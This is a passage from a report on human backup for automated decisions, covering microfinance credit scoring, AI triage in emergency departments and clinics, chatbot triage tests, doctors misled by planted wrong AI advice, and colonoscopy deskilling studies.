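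At four of the five lenders, no automatic loans were in arrears when the project ended, and at all five, automatic loans performed better than ordinary renewals. Flaming and colleagues acknowledge that these results are weak evidence about wider automation, because customers with excellent records were likely to repay anyway. The pilots ran for only three to seven months. They generally did not reduce officers' total workload, because staff still handled much of the paperwork and rules in two countries required checks that the lenders could not automate.

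The pilots' business model shows how profitable automation could weaken human backup. An officer works 19 days a month. A first loan takes 1.25 days, an ordinary renewal one day and an automatic renewal a fifth of a day, so five first loans and ten ordinary renewals take about 16 days. If software handles most renewals, the officer can make 35 loans in the same time, 25 of them automatic renewals. If the software failed, assessing all 35 by hand would take about 36 days, nearly twice the officer's working month.

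AI has since made it possible to offer loans too small to cover the cost of a loan officer's visit. In *Cracking the Credit Code*, a report for the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, the International Finance Corporation (IFC), Singhal and ElShazly (2026) studied 448 firms that score borrowers with unconventional data such as mobile payments. Fully autonomous models were still rare, and many firms combined a model with fixed rules or human judgement.

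Eshandi, a lender in Zambia, is one of the exceptions. Its machine-learning model scores applicants from 0 to 1 based on their mobile-money history. Eshandi automatically approves those who score above 0.9 and typically refuses the rest. In 2024 it approved about 850,000 loans this way, averaging about $20. Singhal and ElShazly point to repeat borrowing as a sign that the scores work, but high scorers receive more loans partly because the score decides who gets them. A stronger test would be to lend to a random sample of applicants who score just below 0.9 and measure how many repay.

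A lender making $20 loans cannot have staff spend a day assessing each one, so its human backup has to be people who monitor overall results and answer complaints. For larger loans, technology can make visits cheaper. Sub-K, an Indian lender with an average loan of $350, conducts about 80% of its assessments by video, which still lets a person see the borrower's home.

Singhal and ElShazly also warn that women who share a phone may receive low scores despite being good borrowers, and that applicants may learn to manipulate the data. One firm told them it had not yet formally audited its model's treatment of women.

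### Documented failures

Well-documented cases of a microlender's automated score setting off a chain of errors are hard to find. Lenders have little reason to publicise such cases, so their scarcity is weak evidence that the systems are safe. After a scoring project with a Kenyan microlender, ADA (2025), a microfinance support organisation in Luxembourg, warned that incorrect settings can significantly distort results. It recommended that staff from several departments review the settings periodically.

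The clearest documented failure comes from payday lending, a related business that makes short, expensive loans to consumers. In 2016 ASIC, Australia's financial services regulator, announced that the online lender Nimble would refund more than 7,000 customers. Nimble's algorithms had not properly accounted for applicants' finances, and the company had not consistently noticed when people were taking one payday loan after another.

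Bright Law's *Is consumer credit decisioning software compliant?* puts the refunds at A$1,590,390 for 7,069 borrowers, or about A$225 each. They were for loans made between July 2013 and July 2015, so the faulty lending continued for two years. The refunds covered only 1.2% of roughly 600,000 loans, according to The Conversation's *Four reasons payday lending will still flourish despite Nimble's $1.5m penalty*, so the company's overall figures might have looked normal throughout. The error here was lending too readily, which left borrowers with debts they may have been unable to afford.

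A badly designed process can also harm borrowers after the loan is made. *Court orders CashnGo to pay $3.5 million penalty for unfair contract terms*, from the regulator ASIC, describes a 2026 case involving more than 47,000 small loans. The lender admitted using unfair terms that gave its automated systems powers over customers who had missed a repayment. People had written those terms, and the software carried them out. The lender also admitted sending thousands of people default notices that did not comply with the law.

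Microfinance has had repayment crises without automated scoring. Bumacov, Ashta and Singh (2017), in *Credit scoring in microfinance*, describe lenders that moved from group loans to individual ones before they had learned to assess individuals properly. Some then pursued defaulters aggressively, and in Nicaragua borrowers in the No Pago ("I don't pay") movement refused to repay. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, legislators imposed strict limits on the whole sector. Bumacov and colleagues propose credit scoring as one way to make individual lending safe on a large scale.

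## AI triage in emergency departments and clinics

Some hospitals now give triage nurses software that suggests how urgent each patient's case is, and clinics use similar tools to question patients before staff speak to them. A wrong rating can harm a patient within hours, much faster than a wrong credit score can harm a borrower.

### Urgency scales and their errors

More than 70% of American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), according to *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*. The ESI runs from level 1, for the most critically ill, to level 5. The nurse chooses a level based on how sick the patient seems and how many resources, such as scans or blood tests, the visit will probably need. In the Manchester Triage System, common in Europe, the nurse follows a flowchart for the patient's main complaint to assign one of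 five colours, from red to blue.

*Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)* (Sibilio, Van Grootven and colleagues, 2026) reports published mis-triage rates of 14.5% to 33%. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million visits to 21 American hospitals and estimated that nurses had mis-triaged about a third. A Relias Media article, *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*, breaks that third down into 28.9% of visits over-triaged, meaning that the nurse rated the patient as more urgent than they were, and 3.3% under-triaged, the opposite error.

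The scale had a sensitivity of only 66% for critically ill patients, so it missed about one in three. The second figure looks reassuring because these patients are a small minority of arrivals.

All these rates depend on how researchers define the correct triage level. Some use later outcomes, such as death or admission to intensive care. By that standard, a patient in agony with a kidney stone could safely have waited. Others ask experts to rate the case again, but the experts may know test results that the nurse did not have. Sibilio's team is developing a standard method at seven Swiss emergency departments and expects final results in 2029.

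### What the software takes in and puts out

A nurse using Infermedica, a Polish product, enters the patient's age, sex and one to three symptoms, and can add medical history and vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure. The program asks follow-up questions, then gives a risk score and recommends a triage colour. Other tools apply machine learning to vital signs, earlier visits and the wording of the nurse's notes to estimate a patient's chance of needing intensive care or a hospital bed. The hospital has to choose how high that estimate must be before the patient moves up the queue.

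A nurse at the desk can change an AI tool's recommendation before the patient sits down, and any nurse or doctor who sees the patient later can raise the priority. TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage* reports that UMass Memorial Health, an American hospital group, is expanding a tool that supports its triage nurses in this way. A symptom checker used at home offers fewer chances for correction, because a patient wrongly advised to stay home never joins a queue where a nurse might notice the mistake.

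### One patient rated too low

A man might arrive with chest pain that has started to ease and an almost normal pulse and blood pressure, even though his main artery is tearing. If the software recommended level 3, a middle level, and the nurse accepted it, this would be a typical error. Kaiser Permanente, the health group that ran the hospitals in Sax's study, said most of the under-triaged patients had received a middle level.

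Over the next three hours, patients rated level 2 keep arriving and go in ahead of him. The triage nurse is busy with new arrivals, so nobody rechecks his blood pressure. The doctors choose their next patient from a list sorted by level, where he looks like someone who can wait. At 9 p.m. he faints, and the staff discover the error.

Researchers have estimated that 0.5% to 2% of patients with tears close to the heart die in each hour after symptoms begin. The risk of death over three hours is therefore roughly 1.5% to 6%, although a correctly rated patient would also have spent some of that time waiting for a scan and a surgeon.

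Other staff can interrupt this sequence. In JournalFeed's *Risk in the Waiting Room*, an emergency doctor who treats children relies on the triage level to decide whom to see first, but expects a nurse who recognises that a child is ill to fetch a doctor immediately, whatever the level. That nurse is usually not the one who did the triage, so the child gets a fresh assessment, though it may come only after the child has left the waiting room.

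### Many patients rated too high

Over-triage can delay care for other patients, even though it seems safer for the individual. Sax told Relias Media that it sends more low-urgency patients into the department's main stream, which slows care for sicker ones.

Suppose 100 patients arrive during a shift, 20 of them truly urgent, and the urgent area can treat 36. If triage wrongly marks 10% of the other 80 as urgent, the area receives 28 patients, which is within its capacity. If triage wrongly marks 30% of them, it receives 44. Eight patients labelled urgent are still waiting at the end of the shift, and if staff treat patients in order of arrival, three or four of those eight will on average be truly urgent. The label is also less informative, because more than half of the patients labelled urgent are not.

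A single software setting can also cause widespread over-triage, because it applies to every patient on every shift. A hospital that lowers its threshold for urgent cases after missing one heart attack could fill its urgent area for weeks before anyone connected the longer waits with the change.

### Checking the waiting room again

Re-assessing patients while they wait is the main fallback when triage rates them as too urgent or not urgent enough. A patient can get worse while waiting, so even a correct triage level can go out of date. A second set of observations can reveal the deterioration, whether the nurse or the program made the first mistake. It can also show that a patient was over-triaged and can be moved down, which frees a place for someone more urgent.

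Regularly checking waiting patients takes a lot of staff time. If 30 people are waiting and each check takes four minutes, checking everyone once an hour requires two nurses who do nothing else. A single nurse would need two hours to check everyone, or four hours if the number waiting doubled. The checks therefore become least frequent when the department is fullest and patients wait longest.

Patients and relatives can ask for a check, and *Not all kids are triaged equally*, from PECARN, an American research network for children's emergency care, advises families to do so. But the study it describes found that nurses more often underestimated the needs of Hispanic, Black and Spanish-speaking children who came in with behavioural health problems. A family that struggles to explain the problem in English may also find it harder to ask for a check, so a department can't rely on requests alone.

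### Four studies of primary-care tools

In *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026) looked for studies that had tested triage tools on real patients as they sought care, and found four. All four tools followed fixed rules or decision trees, and none used machine learning, so the results provide little evidence about newer AI.

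| Country | People or sessions with a usable comparison | Compared with | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 877 | A nurse's assessment | 17.2% | 29% |
| Canada | 581, of whom 300 were in primary care | A doctor's assessment | 2% | 27% of the emergency patients |
| Netherlands | 126 of 4,456 recruited | A nurse's telephone advice | 11% | 8% |
| United States | No single figure reported (1,129 sessions recruited) | Emergency visits in the next 48 hours | 2 of the 16 who went | Not reported |

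Much of the variation comes from how the studies define under-triage. The Canadian researchers counted only missed urgent cases that could have led to harm, while the Finnish figure includes any rating lower than the nurse's. The Finnish tool matched the nurse exactly in only 53.7% of cases, yet its evaluators classed 97.6% of its advice as safe. When Alamoudi and colleagues recalculated three of the studies with a common cut-off between self-care and professional care, they estimated under-triage at 5.9% (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 32.6%).

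No study reported a serious adverse event caused by a tool, but none had systematically assessed adverse events or followed patients long term. The Finnish researchers did review the 21 cases in which the tool's advice seemed unsafe and found no patient whose safety it had compromised.

The studies were also too small to rule out rare harm. The three with comparable results covered 1,303 people. If a tool seriously harmed one user in 1,000, there would be a 27% chance that a sample this size included no such case, even if researchers followed everyone perfectly. At one in 10,000, the chance rises to 88%. English general practices received 8.3 million online requests in October 2025. If such a tool had handled all of them, a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 830 people seriously harmed that month.

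England's health service announced a national rollout of AI triage through the NHS App in 2026, before anyone had published a study tracking its safety in real patients.

### Evidence from emergency departments

More research has been published on machine-learning tools in emergency departments, though most of it measures how well they predict. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies and pooled the results of four that tested models for predicting which adults would become critically ill. The models had an average AUC of 0.874, while conventional triage in the same four studies scored between 0.740 and 0.797. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who later becomes critically ill than to one who does not.

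A better AUC does not tell a hospital how many patients it will miss, because that depends on the threshold. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients are critically ill. Triage then misses

500 × (1 − sensitivity)

of them, and wrongly escalates

9,500 × (1 − specificity)

of the others, where specificity is the share of non-critical patients whom triage correctly leaves alone. At the 66% sensitivity in Sax's study, triage misses 170 critically ill patients. Raising sensitivity to 72% saves 30 of them from being overlooked, but if specificity falls by one percentage point in exchange, another 95 people take up urgent places unnecessarily.

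Ashour and colleagues used the same kind of calculation to project that AI would lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical cases and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. Most departments would probably accept that trade-off if they had room for the extra patients. But these figures are modelled, and the reviewers stress that they do not show better outcomes for patients.

Earlier reviews had less evidence. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (Abdalhalim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found six studies, mostly from single hospitals. In the largest, with 22,272 patients in China, machine learning reduced mis-triage from 1.2% to 0.9%. Because the starting rate was so low, the study probably defined error much more narrowly than Sax, who estimated a rate of a third. In a German study of 378 patients, the symptom app Ada under-triaged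 8.9%. *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025) reviewed eight studies and found that most used past records and that nurses had little involvement.

Boğa (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, compared Infermedica, the ESI and the Manchester system at one busy public hospital in Istanbul, with 6,000 patients in each group. Nurses applied the assigned method in every group.

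| | Infermedica | ESI | Manchester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a doctor | 15 minutes | 25 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Patients with complications | 4.4% | 7.2% | 10.3% |
| Patients in the "poor risk" group | 9.9% | 10.2% | 20.0% |

The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester system. But the last row of the table makes that comparison doubtful, because the share of "poor risk" patients differed between the groups. Boğa defined "poor risk" by vital signs and symptoms on arrival, so random allocation should have produced similar shares in all three groups. Either the Manchester group was sicker from the start, or the triage method influenced the risk rating. Boğa adjusted for vital signs and other differences, but warns against drawing causal conclusions. The paper also describes the study as randomised in some places and observational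 in others.

The study lasted 23 days and excluded the patients in most immediate danger, for whom a triage mistake matters most. Some of the data are hard to explain. Two doctors looked for triage errors in 300 charts per group, but the error rate reported for Infermedica, 0.93%, does not correspond to a whole number of charts. Patient satisfaction averaged exactly 9, 8 and 7 out of 10, and no score in any group was more than one point from the average, which would be unusual in a real survey. The ethics committee's approval is dated seven months after data collection ended. This study is too weak to justify changing a hospital's triage.

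### Chatbots with no clinician behind them

Many people now ask a general chatbot whether they need a doctor. In a 2026 poll by KFF, a health research organisation, 32% of American adults said they had used one for health information in the past year. Among people who got health information from AI, 41% said a major reason was to decide whether to see a professional, according to *CARE-Bench* (2026).

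OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for health questions in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. In 52% of its responses to emergencies, it under-triaged the case, advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department. It also recommended more care than needed in 65% of its responses to cases that needed only home care.

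The 52% is 33 of 64 responses about two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and 28 of the 33 were about asthma. In one asthma case, the chatbot identified rising carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke, none of its 128 responses under-triaged the patient. The chatbot may therefore do worst when the danger depends on how an illness is progressing, which is also what a nurse would look for when re-assessing a patient.

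The chatbot's safeguard for suicidal users was also unreliable. A banner linking to a crisis line is meant to put them in touch with a person, but it appeared in only 4 of 14 written cases. For one patient, it appeared every time the message described symptoms alone and never when the message also included normal laboratory results.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that the test itself caused some of the triage errors. Ramaswamy's team had made the chatbot choose one of four letters and forbidden it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro's team gave the same cases to six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though not to ChatGPT Health. Under-triage of the emergencies was 17% in the original format and 50% when the models answered freely. Every free answer counted as under-triage recommended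 same-day care, and many answers told the patient to go to hospital if a further sign was present. A real patient could check for the sign and reply, but a single-message test cannot measure what happens next.

This makes 52% a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies in general. The advice is still unsafe, because a patient with a severe asthma attack may not be able to wait until the evening. Ramaswamy and colleagues also point out that real users leave out symptoms and misapply good advice.

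Newer models still make such errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them in July 2026 on 150 questions about breathing problems, and let them answer in their own words. Of the 50 questions that called for immediate emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. A nurse has a chance to catch such an error in hospital, but at home the only person checking the answer is the patient, who asked because they did not know it.

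### Should a nurse keep the decision?

The case for AI triage rests on how often people get triage wrong. A tired nurse in a crowded department may overlook a third of critically ill patients, and fatigue does not affect a program. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, ChatGPT 4o matched doctors' ratings of children in 76.1% of cases, while nurses matched them in 53.1%. Grok 3 matched them in 47.0%, so the choice of model matters as much as the choice between AI and a nurse.

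Adding a nurse's prediction to the software's may not improve accuracy. *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a comparison at seven hospitals, covering nearly 50,000 visits and more than 500 nurses. The software was 85.4% accurate at predicting which patients would be admitted, and the nurses were 81.6% accurate, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Combining the two predictions brought no significant improvement. However, predicting admission is different from judging urgency. Someone having a severe allergic reaction needs treatment within minutes but may go home the same day.

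The case for keeping the nurse is partly practical. Most hospital tools depend on the pulse, blood pressure and notes that a nurse collects, so without the nurse the software would lose much of its information. The nurse can also notice that a patient is grey and sweating, which the software cannot take into account unless somebody enters it.

Triage software is most useful as a second opinion when it and the nurse make different mistakes. If a nurse misses 34% of critically ill patients, the software misses 28%, and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only about 10% of these patients. In practice the errors will overlap, because both rely on the same information, such as a normal blood pressure reading. They will overlap more if the nurse sees the software's recommendation first and accepts it, as doctors sometimes do with wrong AI advice. The nurse can keep more of the benefit by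 rating the patient before seeing the software's rating, then reassessing if the software's is higher, although this increases over-triage.

That arrangement is easier to defend than letting the software decide alone, because no large trial has shown that patients do as well without a nurse's judgement. AI can also help without rating how urgent a patient's case is. In a South Korean study that Abdalhalim and colleagues reviewed, software that turned speech into triage notes made documentation 19% faster. If notes take three minutes per patient, that saves almost an hour per 100 arrivals. Nurses could use that time for about 14 four-minute checks in the waiting room, provided the hospital does not cut their hours instead.

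## Doctors as the backup: wrong AI advice and loss of skill

A doctor acting as backup for an AI has to notice its mistakes and be able to work without it. Researchers have tested whether doctors notice mistakes by deliberately giving them wrong advice in controlled trials. The evidence on lost skill is thinner and comes mostly from colonoscopy, where hospitals can count what doctors find with the AI on and off.

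### Planted errors in Pakistan

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues, describes a trial of 44 physicians that ran from June to August 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which included how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o on each one.

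The researchers randomly chose 22 physicians to receive the six recommendations unchanged and gave the other 22 a version with errors planted in three of them. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for naming three plausible diagnoses, listing the findings for and against each, choosing the most likely one and proposing next steps. The graders did not know which version a physician had received.

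Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). For choosing the most likely diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%.

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation on a doctor who reads it. Only half of the second group's cases contained planted errors, so if the harm was confined to those cases, it came to about 28 points in each. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians in the average may never have seen the errors.

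The course clearly did not make its graduates immune. The trial cannot show whether it helped them, because everyone in the trial had taken it, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of this research.

### Wrong advice compared with no advice

Nobody in the trial worked without AI. The 14 points are therefore the gap between flawed advice and good advice, and a hospital deciding whether to use AI at all needs a different comparison. If good advice raises doctors' scores by *g* points over having no AI, the group with flawed advice differs from doctors without AI by

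*g* − 14.

Estimates of *g* vary widely. In another trial by Qazi's team, 58 physicians, also with 20 hours of training, scored 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional online resources, according to the team's university, LUMS. With that gain of 28 points, doctors would score 14 points higher using an AI that was wrong in half of its cases than using no AI. But *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found almost no benefit among 50 American physicians, whose median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. With a gain of 2 points, doctors using the flawed AI would score 12 points lower than without it. The trials used different cases and different doctors, so neither gain necessarily applies to Qazi's physicians.

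No hospital would knowingly use an AI that was wrong half the time. If a share *e* of its advice is wrong, and each wrong recommendation costs 28 points compared with a right one, the net effect of using it is

*g* − 28*e*.

With a gain of 2 points, the AI does more harm than good once about 7% of its advice is wrong. With a gain of 10 points, that threshold rises to about 36%. The formula treats all points as equal, but a missed emergency matters more than an incomplete list of findings.

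GPT-4 alone scored 92% in Goh's trial, well above the doctors who were using it. In the LUMS trial, the AI alone also outscored the doctors it was assisting, but doctors beat it in 31% of cases. Qazi said these cases involved red flags and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. Doctors can be a useful backup even when their average score is lower than the AI's, provided they can tell which cases they would handle better.

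### Warnings from three other models

Since training had not been enough, the Lahore team tried warning doctors about individual recommendations. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained errors in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, beside each recommendation, a percentage and a coloured light. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

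According to the registry entry of the same name on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the researchers planned to choose the colour by having three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light would be red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only if it was 100%.

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%, and two of the models rate a wrong recommendation at 98% and 95%. If the third model rates it at 60%, the average is 84% and the doctor sees a red light. If the third model also overrates it, at 90%, the average is 94% and the light turns orange, as it would for plenty of correct advice.

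The three models are most likely to fail together when they were trained on the same mistaken source, such as an outdated guideline, or when the case notes leave out something important. A model can't flag a drug as unsafe with a blood thinner if the notes don't mention that the patient takes one. If each model independently missed a fifth of wrong recommendations, fewer than 1% would get past all three. But if all three missed one wrong recommendation in ten for a shared reason, and each still independently missed a fifth of the rest, almost 11% would get through.

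One of the three models, GPT-5.1, had also given the advice. This probably mattered little in the trial, because the researchers had inserted the errors themselves and GPT-5.1 was not especially likely to rate them highly. In ordinary use, the errors would be GPT-5.1's own, and it would be more likely to do so. A hospital could leave GPT-5.1 out of the panel, but that would not help with mistakes the other models also make.

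The trial can't separate the effect of the lights from that of the accuracy figure, and it is unclear what a green light on a wrong answer would do. Evidence on citations suggests it could be harmful. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with AI, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the AI's answer came with a source that seemed to support it, physicians adopted correct advice 77% of the time instead of 34%, but they resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time instead of 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy even when the AI displayed a visual explanation.

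### Radiologists and pathologists

Before chatbots reached the clinic, researchers had found the same weakness in specialists reading images. In a 2023 experiment that Sánchez describes, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product but the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

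| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms on which the AI gave wrong advice. As in Lahore, the comparison is between right and wrong advice, so the table does not show how the radiologists would have done on those mammograms without AI.

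A 2026 eye-tracking study makes that comparison for errors of omission. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity for cancers the AI failed to mark was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. Readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that there was nothing to find. The size of the drop is uncertain because the study had only ten readers and its cases were chosen to include many AI errors.

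People can mislead doctors just as easily. In another experiment Sánchez cites, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it to either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount. A hospital that replaced the AI with a senior colleague's opinion would still have to worry about doctors deferring to wrong advice.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found what looks like a smaller harm. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, once unaided and again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate. AI improved their results overall, but about 7% of the time, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's. Earlier studies in other specialties had found rates of 6% to 11%.

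The same experiment measured anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has been shown. A common measure divides the distance an expert moves by the distance to the advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate).

A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees 60% from the AI and settles on 50% has a score of 0.5. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's number influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. Moving halfway can be reasonable, since averaging two independent estimates of similar quality usually improves on either, but it is a mistake when the AI is badly wrong.

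The experts had a time limit on half of the images, and they relied more on the AI for those. They did not switch from a right answer to a wrong one more often under time pressure, but their errors were larger when they did. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

### From written cases to a ward

All the experiments with planted errors used far more wrong advice than a hospital would tolerate, so that the researchers would have enough errors to measure. If an AI were wrong in 2% of cases, a physician with six cases would have only an 11% chance of seeing an error, and all 44 physicians in Lahore would together have seen about five. A hospital might plant errors to check its own staff for the same reason.

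The experiments show that doctors can be misled, but not how often this happens in practice. Doctors who see an error in every second case may become suspicious and catch more errors than they would on a ward, where automation complacency is more likely. But some participants may have been less careful than usual because no patient would be harmed.

Written cases also leave out much of what protects a real patient. A doctor who doubts a recommendation can examine the patient again, order a blood test or ask a colleague, and a wrong diagnosis may become obvious when the treatment does not work. But part of the doctor's job is already done in a written case, because someone has picked out the relevant facts and put them in order. Physicians in Lahore also had more than 12 minutes for each case, without interruption. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary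 Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies have used such fixed cases instead of consultations in which the doctor is still gathering information.

The limited evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who did not. A classification program could barely distinguish the two sets, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The researchers took this as strong evidence that doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's content. However, the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly wrote what the doctors would have written anyway, and the comparison did not test what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

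### Colonoscopy in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can analyse the video live and mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill at colonoscopy is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Four Polish centres introduced such a system at the end of 2021 for a trial in which it was switched on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares how 19 endoscopists performed on the days without AI with performance in the three months before the system arrived. All 19 had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience.

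| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), a relative drop of about a fifth. It fell at all four centres and for most of the endoscopists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cited this study as evidence of lost skill, so the two are not separate findings.

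A hospital that compared only the last two columns, days with and without AI, would conclude that AI raised detection by about 3 points, although detection with AI was no better than before the system arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may also have overstated the benefit, because doctors in the comparison group had already grown used to AI.

Detection of the most dangerous growths did not show the same drop. Endoscopists found 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before and 0.063 afterwards, and cancer in six patients before and eight afterwards. There were too few cases to rule out a difference.

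### Other explanations for the fall

The study looked back at records and did not randomly choose which endoscopists were exposed to AI, so other changes that winter could have contributed to the result. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the four centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, so the later patients may have differed from the earlier ones.

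The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. In fact, more of the later patients were men, who tend to have more adenomas. But the reason for the examination was missing from the records in 37% of cases, so it is hard to know whether the two groups were alike in other ways.

The detection rate with AI is another reason for doubt. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that AI raises detection by about 8 points, so the Polish rate with AI should have been well above 28.4%, but it was 25.3%. The endoscopists may have become less attentive even with the AI running, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rates both with and without AI.

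Chance may also have exaggerated the result. The largest falls were at the two centres with the highest rates at the start, and a centre that has an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three even if nothing changes. The study also lacks data on how long the endoscopists spent looking, so it cannot show whether they had begun to hurry as the number of patients grew.

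If AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. These doctors still did 47% of their later examinations without AI, so they were still practising, and three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over decades. Bainbridge's operators lost their skill because they no longer used it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that reliance on AI leaves doctors less motivated, focused and responsible when it is off. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they had AI. A habit of waiting for the AI to mark a growth would be easier to correct than a loss of knowledge, but it would harm patients just as much.

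### Later studies in Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure related to, but not the same as, the adenoma rate.

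| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. Afterwards, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start, and of the six experienced endoscopists, three had improved and three had declined. A loss of skill is still possible, because the margin of error for the experienced group allows a fall from 28% to about 23%. Some of the inexperienced endoscopists did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and they had been gaining experience all along, which could have hidden some harm.

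Pedersen's team describes a 2026 study by Okumura and colleagues, which also found that doctors' detection without AI did not decline over three years and improved among those who were already good at it. Over three years, those doctors could have improved for reasons unrelated to AI.

Another worry is that trainees may never learn to work unaided. But in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that endoscopists trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those trained conventionally. The study covered only six people, so differences in talent could account for much of the result.

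The Polish and Norwegian findings may both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once doctors stop. A hospital whose AI suddenly fails is more like the Polish case, because its doctors were relying on the system the day before. If the harm does fade, they would perform worst at the start of the outage, and a study that averages their results over several months could miss the early drop.

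## Breast screening in Sweden: replacing one of two readers

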